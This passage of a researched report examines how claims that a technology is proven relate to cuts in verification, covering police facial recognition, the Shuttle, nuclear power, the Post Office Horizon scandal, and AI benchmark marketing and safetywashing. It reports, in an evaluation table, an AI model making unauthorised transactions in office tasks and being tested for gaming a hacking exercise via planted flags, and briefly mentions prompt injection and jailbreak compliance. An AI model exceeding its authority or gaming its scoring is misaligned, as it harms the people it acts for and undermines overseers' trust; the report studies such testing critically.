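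The harm from a false alert also depends on what officers do next. Thompson, one of the two people who brought the case, said his bank cards and passport did not convince police that the software was wrong. This is his own account, but it closely resembles the automation bias psychologists have found in experiments.

Official testing continued after the 2023 result. The Home Office commissioned National Physical Laboratory (2025) to evaluate different software, made by Cognitec, which police use to search stored images in the Police National Database. NEC's software had done this kind of search perfectly in the earlier study. After the Cognitec results, DIGIT reported, the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners spoke of "a concerning in-built bias" and attributed the lack of known harm more to luck than to design. The data protection regulator was disappointed that nobody had told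 it sooner. An official who heard only that NPL had tested police facial recognition and found it fair would have been badly misled about the national database.

Essex Police paused live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to Biometric Update's *National Physical Laboratory*. Evaluations of software from its supplier, Corsight, followed. In one, National Physical Laboratory (2026), the testers reused data from 2022. Reusing data makes a new test cheaper, but the test can't show how the software performs with newer cameras or on different streets.

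A low rate of false alerts also doesn't show that a system is worth buying, because a system that never raises an alert has no false ones. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces. The software made one false match and did not lead directly to any arrests.

In November 2026, the Home Office announced an independent watchdog for police technology and a requirement for rigorous independent tests for bias. The announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), also described a new algorithm for searching stored images as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". This is a stronger claim than Mansfield made for NEC's software, and no finite test could prove it. Yet the Home Office made it while promising more verification, the opposite of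 what the hypothesis predicts. The Home Office said its public consultation had shown a need for stronger safeguards, and the problems with the national database may have added to the pressure.

More testing will still need money. The Home Office mentioned an £11 million investment to triple the number of facial recognition vans, but gave no figure for the watchdog or the tests.

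## What happened to safety checks when earlier technologies were declared proven?

The Home Office promised more testing, but the people in charge of the Space Shuttle, American nuclear reactors and the British Post Office's accounting software declared their technology reliable and then reduced, postponed or ended checks that might have shown otherwise. After each technology failed, official inquiries obtained internal documents and questioned witnesses, so there is better evidence about the motives for these decisions than for decisions about AI budgets.

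### The Shuttle becomes "operational"

After four test flights, NASA declared the Space Shuttle operational in 1982. It also deactivated the ejection seats, leaving later crews with no escape system. In January 1986, the Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in a joint of one of the booster rockets.

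*The Silent Safety Program*, a chapter of the Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, is about the staff who should have noticed the danger. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned them. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the safety workforce shrank as the number of flights grew.

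Marshall had data showing that O-ring problems were becoming more frequent, but nobody had analysed the trend. O-rings in the joint that failed had shown a problem only once in the first nine flights. They eroded or leaked on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last. Marshall's director of reliability said afterwards that once someone put the figures together, the pattern "just jumps off the page".

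The commissioners inferred that NASA had let its safety offices shrink because it expected "routine" flights to need less checking, which they called the "apparent reason". A change to NASA's reporting rules is better evidence. In March 1983, NASA stopped requiring its project offices to tell the Shuttle's overall managers about most safety problems and trends. Martin Raines, the safety director who proposed the change, wrote in a memo after the Challenger accident that the old requirements were not productive for the Shuttle's operational phase. By then he had a reason to make the decision look like sensible policy, but his explanation fits the timing of the change, and none of the monthly problem reports that Marshall issued in 1984 and 1985 went to those managers.

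NASA had also planned some reductions before anyone could know how well the Shuttle would fly. Its Crew Safety Panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978, but NASA meant it to last only through design, development and test flights. The panel had effectively stopped working by 1980, two years before the announcement. A plan to stop checking at a set stage can take effect even if nobody believes the technology is ready.

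Richard Truly ran NASA's space flight office when the Shuttle returned to service. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) quotes him as saying that calling the Shuttle operational had not "fooled anybody within the program", but had sent the public a signal that "shouldn't have been sent". Both he and Raines could be right, because staff can know that a vehicle is still experimental and follow the rules for an operational one because those rules now apply.

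The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) put more weight on NASA's drive to reach 24 flights a year, and accepted that Congress and the administration had contributed to the pressure. It also disagreed with the Rogers Commission about communication, concluding that information about the faulty joint had reached every level of Shuttle management, including in a detailed briefing at headquarters, and that managers had failed to act on it. If so, more safety staff might have produced another warning that managers ignored.

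The committee, which had authorised the Shuttle's funding and was NASA's main overseer in the House, also made the unusual admission that it had perhaps accepted successful flights as a sign that everything behind them was sound. This is close to what the hypothesis about AI budgets predicts, since legislators relaxed their scrutiny of a technology that seemed to work. But they were reacting to the Shuttle's flights as well as to NASA's claims, and the admission does not mention any particular safety budget.

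### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

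Engineers disagreed about how likely the main engines were to fail. Those at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, those at Marshall estimated 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Management's figure was again 1 in 100,000.

The managers could not have derived their estimate from flight experience. By the 3/n rule, the 24 flights before Challenger's last were compatible with a loss rate as high as about 12%. The launch range's safety officer had looked instead at earlier solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought special care might bring that rate below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA retired the Shuttle in 2011 after losing two in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68, which was slightly worse than the engineers had estimated.

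Feynman offered two possible reasons for the managers' figure. They may have sincerely believed it, or they may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success "to ensure the supply of funds". In the second case, the claim was meant to raise spending on the Shuttle as a whole. It could still have reduced spending on checks, since an agency that has told its funders the risk is 1 in 100,000 can't easily ask them for more safety inspectors.

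NASA's software testing was much better. One group tested new code step by step, then an independent group tested it as a customer would, looking for faults. Serious errors had reached that late stage only about six times. Yet managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the Shuttle's history. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program could cause errors in another. He advised NASA to save money by making fewer changes, which would reduce the need for tests without weakening them.

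Checks can also weaken without saving any money. When engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring by a third of its radius, officials noted that a ring failed in tests only when cut a full radius deep, and said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The ring's designers had not expected any erosion, so there was no safety factor. The review still took place and probably cost as much as before, but earlier successful flights had lowered the standard for passing it.

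### A "mature and reliable" vehicle

The Challenger disaster led NASA to do much more checking. NASA spent 32 months redesigning the boosters before it flew again, and a White House committee later put the cost of recovering from the disaster at $12 billion, including a replacement Shuttle. By the mid-1990s, as many as 4,000 people may have worked on safety, reliability and quality, at a cost of more than $350 million, according to the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team (1995).

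NASA set up a new safety office at headquarters in July 1986, but the safety offices at its field centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. A congressional review criticised this arrangement in 1990, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that it had never changed.

In early 1991, less than three years after Shuttle flights resumed following the Challenger accident, NASA set a goal of cutting the Shuttle budget by 3% to 5% a year for five years. This was partly due to a perception that it had overreacted to the accident and built a bloated safety programme. Daniel Goldin, who took over as head of NASA in 1992, pushed for further savings. He said in 1994 that warnings about the effect of budget cuts on Shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap".

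Goldin then asked Christopher Kraft, a former director of the Johnson Space Center, to lead the review team and recommend ways to cut operating costs significantly. The Kraft report, released in early 1995, called the Shuttle "a mature and reliable system" that was "about as safe as today's technology will provide". The report argued that because the vehicle was mature, NASA could hand daily operations to a single contractor and oversee them much less. It also advised NASA to restructure and reduce safety and quality staff "without reducing safety".

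Kraft's team had some reasonable arguments. Too many layers of checking can weaken people's sense of responsibility, since each inspector may assume that another will catch a mistake. The team also wrote that managers were hiding behind a "safety shield" to avoid decisions that carried any risk. Workers replaced about 150 pieces of hardware between flights, although an average flight had only ten or so faults, most of them trivial. But replacing so many parts may have been one reason there were so few faults.

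The claim that the Shuttle was mature rested on more than 65 successful launches. With one loss, its failure rate was about 1.5%, which would be unacceptable for an airliner. The Shuttle may still have been as safe as the technology allowed, but that would not establish how much checking it needed. In 1989, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had already estimated the Shuttle's reliability at 97% to 99%, and noted that at 98% there was an even chance of losing another one within 34 flights.

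NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel objected to the Kraft report within months, saying that calling the Shuttle's systems mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". In August 1995, José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to defend having government and contractor engineers check each other's work. He wrote that this was expensive but was the main reason for the Shuttle's success.

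NASA took Kraft's advice anyway, and in 1996 it signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a company owned by two of NASA's largest Shuttle contractors. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, and it kept 35% of whatever it saved. Kennedy Space Center reduced its mandatory government inspections by more than 80%.

In November 1996, the advisory panel reviewed the change and found that it had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, NASA asked the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team for another review. The team found that NASA had "diluted or removed" valuable oversight. By early 2000, NASA had accepted that its staff cuts had gone too far, and it announced that its human space flight centres would hire several hundred people.

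On 1 February 2003, the Shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) listed the mistaken view of the Shuttle as "operational rather than developmental" among the organisational causes, along with years of tight resources, schedule pressure and reliance on past success. In another chapter, the board reported serious deficiencies in quality assurance, including missing inspections, but said they were unrelated to the accident.

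That chapter also describes how weak checks can make a system look reliable. Between October 2000 and March 2003, Kennedy's inspectors carried out 141,127 inspections in which they could have rejected work, and recorded only 20 rejections, or 0.014%. Managers had discouraged them from formally rejecting work and told them to help the contractor fix mistakes instead. Nobody recorded the mistakes they fixed this way. Anyone who judged the work by the rejection rate alone would have seen little need for more inspectors.

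The board did not want NASA simply to restore every old inspection. The list of required inspections left out many critical items and included some unnecessary ones, so better checking might not always have cost more. After the accident, NASA set up an engineering and safety centre, separate from the Shuttle programme, to run its own tests and analyses.

### Was the claim or the budget responsible?

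NASA would have cut the Shuttle's costs in the 1990s even if nobody had called it mature. The Cold War was over, and the agency was trying to build a space station without a larger budget. In 1994, the White House budget office ruled that any overspending on the station had to come out of the human space flight budget, where the Shuttle was the only other large programme. In 1997 alone, NASA moved $190 million from the Shuttle to the station.

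The timing also counts against the Kraft report as the main cause, since most of the steep reductions came in the first half of the decade. The report also came from a team whose job was to find savings. According to *Space Shuttle*, a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the Shuttle's requirements still exceeded its projected budgets by at least 10% a year for 1996 to 2000, so managers had to cut something.

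However, the cuts did not fall evenly, as the figures from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board show.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's budget in 2002 dollars, 1993–2002 | $17.1 billion | $14.9 billion | −13% |
| Contractor staff on the Shuttle, 1993–2002 | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA staff on the Shuttle, 1993–2002 | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
| Contractor inspections at Marshall, 1990–2002 | 821,000 | 461,000 | −44% |
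| Government inspection points at Marshall, 1990–2002 | 49,000 | 13,700 | −72% |

The Shuttle program's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power, while NASA's overall budget fell much less. Spending on the space station accounts for most of that difference, but it doesn't explain why government inspections at Marshall fell so much further than the contractors' own. A manager who only needed to save money could have cut both by the same proportion.

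The Kraft report argued that a mature vehicle needed less government oversight, which may explain the reductions. But Goldin also wanted to withdraw NASA's engineers so they could work on the station and on sending people to Mars, and both the White House and Congress favored outsourcing. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that budget pressure determined how much NASA would save, while the claim of maturity made it easier to cut independent checks to achieve those savings. Even that is uncertain, because some of Marshall's reduction came before 1995 and the annual totals depend partly on how often the Shuttle flew.

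### Water-cooled reactors and the breeder

By the late 1960s, power companies were ordering water-cooled reactors in large numbers, and the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, regarded them as proven. Milton Shaw, who ran its reactor development division, gave priority to the breeder reactor, which produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. He thought strict engineering standards would keep water-cooled reactors safe and the companies selling them could pay for much of the remaining research.

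These reactors had become so large that if the fuel melted, the building around the reactor might not contain it. Safety therefore depended on the emergency system that floods the core with water after a pipe breaks. In tests on a small mock-up in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam pressure kept most of the emergency water from reaching the core. The mock-up was too small to show what would happen in a real power station. The AEC was building a larger test reactor to find out, but the project was years behind schedule, partly because of Shaw's demands for quality. The AEC did not run the reactor's first test with a nuclear core until December 1978.

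The AEC opened public hearings on emergency cooling in January 1972. They took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Critics questioned researchers from the AEC's own laboratories, some of whom doubted the computer models behind the safety rules. That September, the journalist Robert Gillette reported in *Science* that researchers thought Shaw's division had neglected the safety of water-cooled reactors in favour of the breeder. In 1973, the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research out of Shaw's division, and he resigned.

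The link between the claim and the budget is more direct here than for the Shuttle, because Shaw both considered the technology proven and controlled the research money. But he had other reasons to favour the breeder. Many experts expected uranium to run short, and President Nixon made the breeder a national priority in 1971. Because the budget was limited, water-cooled reactors might have lost research money even if Shaw had worried about them more. The AEC also changed course without waiting for a disaster, after public questioning exposed disagreement among its experts.

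A better-known reliability claim came from a study the AEC commissioned from a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published the final version that October. The team traced the ways equipment could fail and estimated the probability of each combination of failures. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one every 200 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

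Most people read only the executive summary, which compared nuclear accidents with other dangers and suggested that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people in a single accident. Supporters of nuclear power widely used this comparison, which counted deaths soon after an accident but left out later deaths from cancer.

In 1978, an independent group under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the NRC. The group thought the method was valuable but found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results, and that the summary described the full report poorly. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary. Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

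The Rasmussen study is weak evidence that claims of reliability reduce spending on checks, because research on water-cooled reactors had grown since the hearings and the study was itself an expensive form of verification. Its summary was less useful than its neglected finding that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, the accident that had dominated the hearings. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and turned down the emergency cooling. The cooling system itself had worked, so the AEC had been partly right about the hardware.

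President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by John Kemeny, concluded that years without injuries to the public had turned a belief in the safety of nuclear plants into a conviction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then paid for more research on small leaks, operators and severe accidents, and the industry founded an institute to inspect its own plants. But the NRC's research budget peaked in the early 1980s and fell for much of the rest of the decade, even though a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986.

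### The Post Office's Horizon software

In 1999, the British Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu Services, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the local manager, or sub-postmaster, responsible. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most of them. For years, the Post Office told courts, journalists and Parliament that Horizon was robust.

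English law strengthened the Post Office's claim that Horizon, its accounting system, was reliable. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed the rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, called it impractical. Courts could then presume that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster who blamed Horizon therefore had to find evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the system, held the technical records.

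This presumption can be badly wrong even for a system that almost never fails. Suppose that in any month, a software error creates a false shortfall at one branch in 10,000, and theft creates a real one at another branch in 10,000. Horizon is then right for 99.99% of branches, yet half of the shortfalls come from the software. Courts needed to know how often an unexplained shortfall was the software's fault, which they could not work out from Horizon's accuracy across all branches.

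In 2010, as complaints grew, a Post Office manager named Rod Ismay wrote an internal report giving reasons for confidence in Horizon. He later told the public inquiry that his task had been to list the reassuring arguments, and that he had not investigated the complaints. In the report, he advised against an independent review, warning that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court and would have to halt its prosecutions if it appeared to doubt its own system. Of the three cases, this one provides the clearest evidence that a reliability claim discouraged verification. The Post Office had a reason to avoid a check whether or not anyone believed the claim, because its prosecutions depended on the claim and a check could have made them fail.

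Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired an outside firm, Second Sight, in 2012. The firm's interim report in July 2013 described two software defects that had affected 76 branches, but said it had so far found no system-wide problems, which the Post Office emphasised. Second Sight then examined individual complaints and said the Post Office was withholding documents the firm needed. The Post Office ended the firm's work in March 2015, shortly before its final report.

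Horizon's faults came to light because sub-postmasters sued. In December 2019, the High Court found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that bugs had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, but that the current version was much better. The case depended on private funding, which paid for experts to examine Fujitsu's records. Few individual defendants could have afforded such an examination. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions.

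In July 2025, the inquiry's chair, Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report. It found that senior Post Office staff knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make mistakes, yet the organisation kept up the fiction that Horizon's data were always accurate. By the time it was published, compensation had passed £1 billion, far more than any plausible software audit would have cost. Reform of the presumption has been slower. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how courts should treat computer records only in January 2025, more than five years after the High Court's judgment.

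### The cases without an inquiry

Belief in the claim that a technology was proven seems to have mattered most in the nuclear case, where Shaw apparently thought water-cooled reactors needed less of his division's attention. At NASA, the claim gave managers under financial pressure a respectable reason to spend less on checks. At the Post Office, managers had an interest in protecting the claim itself. An AI company or government could reduce testing for any of these reasons, and an experiment that measured only whether people believed a claim would miss the last two.

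People inside or close to each organisation had also given specific warnings before its technology failed. Independent checking did not always require a new institution, because NASA had its advisory panel, the AEC had its laboratories, and the Post Office had hired Second Sight. Their findings had little immediate effect when the managers who received them could ignore the advice, control the research money or end the contract.

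These cases cannot show how often a reliability claim leads to harmful cuts, because only disasters get inquiries. Suppose managers declare 100 technologies proven and reduce checks on all of them, and five later fail. A historian who reads the five inquiries will find reduced checks every time, even if the reductions caused none of the failures and saved a great deal of money on the other 95. Investigators also know that the technology failed, which makes an earlier staff cut look more reckless than it may have seemed at the time.

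Airlines were right to reduce some of their maintenance checks. They once overhauled many parts after a fixed number of flying hours, whether or not the parts showed signs of wear. In the 1960s, airlines and regulators studied failure records and found that these overhauls did little to make many parts more reliable. F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines described the results in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978). United spent 66,000 hours of labour on major structural inspections of the Boeing 747 before reaching an interval of 20,000 flying hours between inspections. Under the older approach, the smaller and simpler DC-8 had needed more than 4 million hours of labour to reach the same interval.

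Kraft's team hoped to drop some Shuttle inspections, as airlines had done with their planes, but the Shuttle had flown only about 65 times, and one of its first 25 flights had ended in disaster. The airlines had records from huge numbers of flights. They decided part by part which inspections to drop, and kept collecting failure data so that they could reverse a decision that turned out badly.

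## Do companies market their test results, and does that reduce demand for more testing?

The airlines that dropped inspections had collected the failure records themselves, whereas AI buyers usually have to rely on results that the seller chose to publish. Companies use these results to sell their products, and regulators and researchers have documented claims that went well beyond the tests behind them. Whether such claims reduce demand for further testing is much less certain. The most relevant measurements come from mortgage bonds and website privacy seals. In AI, the boldest claims have sometimes attracted more testers.

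### Matching a claim to its test

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), suggests that policymakers ask exactly what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match.

Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It is weaker evidence about specialist science in general, because GPQA has no medicine, engineering or open-ended questions. It is poor evidence of general graduate-level reasoning, though some developers have cited it as roughly that. Salaudeen and colleagues blame the interpretation of the scores more than the test.

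The same questions work on OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and the slogan from its launch.

| Possible claim | What OpenAI tested | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra leaves forbidden targets alone in a hacking exercise | Flags planted around very hard problems, none of which Astra attacked | Yes, within the limits set by the number of runs |
| Astra stays within its authority in office work | Deliberately tricky tasks, with unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8%, or 4.3% with instructions on when to ask | No, though ordinary work would be easier |
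| Astra is the world's most aligned model | Comparisons with OpenAI's previous model and, for safe computer use, with a rival's | Only in part |

Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish criteria that a tester can measure directly, such as the rate of unauthorised transactions, from constructs that can't be measured directly, such as alignment. OpenAI would therefore also need to show that its tests cover the main ways a model can be misaligned. The hacking exercise covers one of them quite well, because Astra solved very few of the assigned problems and so had a strong incentive to find another way to score. It didn't use the one OpenAI had planted.

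Readers can answer all three questions from OpenAI's card, but not from its slogan, which contains almost none of the information they need. Even a careful reader of the card, however, can't tell which tests OpenAI ran and left out.

### Choosing which test to report

A company with an average model can usually find a test that makes the model look better than average. If a model has an even chance of finishing in the top half on each of three unrelated tests, its chance of doing so on at least one is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

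Some AI safety tests are almost this unrelated. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three benchmarks for agents. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task a model completes. InjecAgent measures whether it resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in material it reads. R-Judge asks it to decide whether records of other agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and each of these models came first on one of the measures:

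| Model | Avoided harmful tasks (AgentHarm) | Resisted hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Recognised safe behaviour as safe (R-Judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 (best) | 0.32 | 0.04 (worst) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.42 | 0.94 (best) | 0.79 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 (best) |

Llama-3.1-8B may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because it is a small model and couldn't finish the harmful tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks measure different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. This becomes a problem for buyers only when a company presents one benchmark as a measure of general safety.

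A company can also choose a flattering way to score the same answers. R-Judge's headline score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its score is therefore

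F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 52.7%, so the program scores 0.69. That beats five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues scored, all of which could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. The program's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5, the same as guessing.

Companies have had even more control over their scores on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that the Arena let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the researchers studied. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On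 the Arena's scale, a model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of votes against its rival:

1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64

Some of that gain could be real, since a company that picks the best of ten different models has a better model to sell. But Singh and colleagues also submitted multiple versions to the live site and found that this gave an advantage even when the versions were identical or nearly so, so the winner was mostly lucky in those cases. The size of the advantage depends on how much the scores vary. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points needs a standard deviation of about 65. Scores for versions of a nearly finished model may well vary less than that.

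A high score can mislead even if the company hasn't cherry-picked its results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many models may have been trained on data from the benchmarks used to test them, and most developers neither track nor disclose this.

### Safetywashing, then and now

In 2024, Ren and colleagues calculated a general capability score for each of a large set of models and found that the models' scores on many safety benchmarks correlated closely with it. A developer could therefore make a model more capable in the usual way and report the result as progress on safety, a practice known as safetywashing.

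Such a report can be accurate, since a model that knows more medicine will probably give less dangerous medical advice. But a buyer who has already seen the capability scores learns little from a safety test that correlates strongly with them, so the test has little value to that buyer, however much it cost to run.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem, which is that tests of the same kind of safety often rank models differently. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as bias or refusal. Rankings within the same safety group were often only weakly correlated. This could mean that some of the benchmarks are bad, or that researchers mean several different things by a word like "bias".

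BBQ is a set of questions about people from different social groups, and its accuracy score is supposed to measure bias. Desai and colleagues found that this score was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. Companies often report it as their only bias result when they release a commercial model. A company whose new model reasons better could therefore announce that the model is less biased, even if the way it treats people has not changed much.

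Whether a safety score tracks capability can depend on the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues found that F1 scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard test of knowledge, but the correlation was 0.16 when they scored how often models recognised safe behaviour as safe. Some benchmarks also seem to measure something beyond knowledge. After the researchers adjusted for knowledge, AgentHarm still had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of whether models obey harmful requests under jailbreaks.

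*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper at a leading machine learning conference, uses "safety washing" to mean any systematic overestimate of safety by current tests, and proposes an index that auditors could use to detect it. This broader definition doesn't require intent, which is hard to establish from a benchmark score. It also fits the argument of *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) that safety depends on users and circumstances as well as the model. For example, the knowledge that lets a model tutor a chemistry student can also help someone who wants to hurt people.

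### When the claim covers more than the test

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive advertising, alleged that the model behind the tool could effectively classify only academic writing. According to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Even if the 98% figure was right for academic writing, somebody checking a blog post could not rely on it.

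After lawyers embarrassed themselves by citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, some legal research companies began to advertise that their tools avoided hallucinations or guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations. These tools search a database of legal documents and give the results to a language model, which writes the answer. A Thomson Reuters executive said in 2024 that this method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research tool.

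Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, ran a preregistered test of tools from Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis on more than 200 legal questions. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, which was better than GPT-4 without a legal database but still far above zero. The LexisNexis tool answered 65% of questions accurately, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool answered 42% accurately.

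Part of the gap comes from how "hallucination" is defined. A company could reasonably call its citations free of hallucinations if every case it cites exists, but Magesh and colleagues also counted answers that were wrong about the law or about what a source said. In one example, the LexisNexis tool described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. A lawyer who checked only that the case was real would have missed the error. The advertising therefore encouraged lawyers to check only that cases exist, which left them more exposed to errors they could catch only through the slower work of checking the law and what the sources say.

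Some of the questions contained false premises, so these error rates probably overstate how often the tools failed in everyday use. The tools have also had time to improve. In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI gave 200 research questions to three newer legal products and ChatGPT, and all four beat a baseline set by human lawyers. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* reported that the market leaders were absent. Some vendors had agreed to be tested on legal research for an earlier report, then declined when Vals made it a separate study. A suspicious buyer might infer that their tools would have done badly, but a vendor could also have disliked the method.

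Companies can mislead buyers with an accurate figure by leaving out the test conditions. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most AI companies reported their models' dangerous capabilities either with safeguards or without them, but not both. Testing without safeguards shows what someone could do after getting round them, while testing with safeguards shows how hard getting round them might be.

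Their demonstration used models that are now old, but it shows why both figures matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70% to 75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry, so they would look equally dangerous on that test alone. But when the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, which on its own would make it look as safe as o1. However, Gemini had answered only 45% of the original questions, so a successful jailbreak of o1 would probably have given an attacker more.

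### Ignoring a public result and borrowing a tester's name

IntelliVision, a Californian company, sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. From late 2018 to early 2024, it made claims on its website such as "zero gender or racial bias", and it told trade customers that its software was among the most accurate on the market. During the same period, it submitted algorithms for testing to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement institute, which publishes the results.

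In its December 2024 complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC compared the company's advertising with its NIST test results. Error rates differed by sex and by region of birth. In December 2023, IntelliVision was not in NIST's top 100 on one measure, how often software fails to recognise that two pictures show the same person. The company said it had trained its software on millions of faces, but the FTC alleged that it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* found slightly better rankings, 74th and 95th, in two categories of a separate NIST test, but these don't support the advertising either.

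IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. If they are true, the case suggests that independent testing may not be enough to correct false claims. The advertising continued for years even though a government laboratory had done the testing and put the results online, where buyers could read them for free.

Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners for schools and stadiums, drew attention to outside tests. The company said its scanners could detect all weapons. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* describes two reports on the scanners by an American research centre for stadium security. The scanners scored 2.84 out of 3 in the public report, but in the private one they scored 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives, which they had missed in 42% of 24 walkthroughs.

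That is 10 misses, too few for a precise estimate. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%, but even 22% would mean the scanners don't detect all weapons. Emails showed that an Evolv employee had used "track changes" to delete the 1.3 score and a sentence about inconsistent detection of knives from a draft. The centre said it had used the feature only to collect feedback. Evolv argued that publishing the scanners' weaknesses would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold details about particular knives, but a weaker reason to hide the overall score, which would help a school more than an attacker.

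In February 2024, Evolv announced that testers including a British government security agency had found its scanners "highly effective". Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports that the agency does not do this kind of testing. Evolv changed its announcement to say that a British company, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" the system to the agency's standards. Metrix replied that it had tested the scanners but not validated them, because judging the results was outside its remit.

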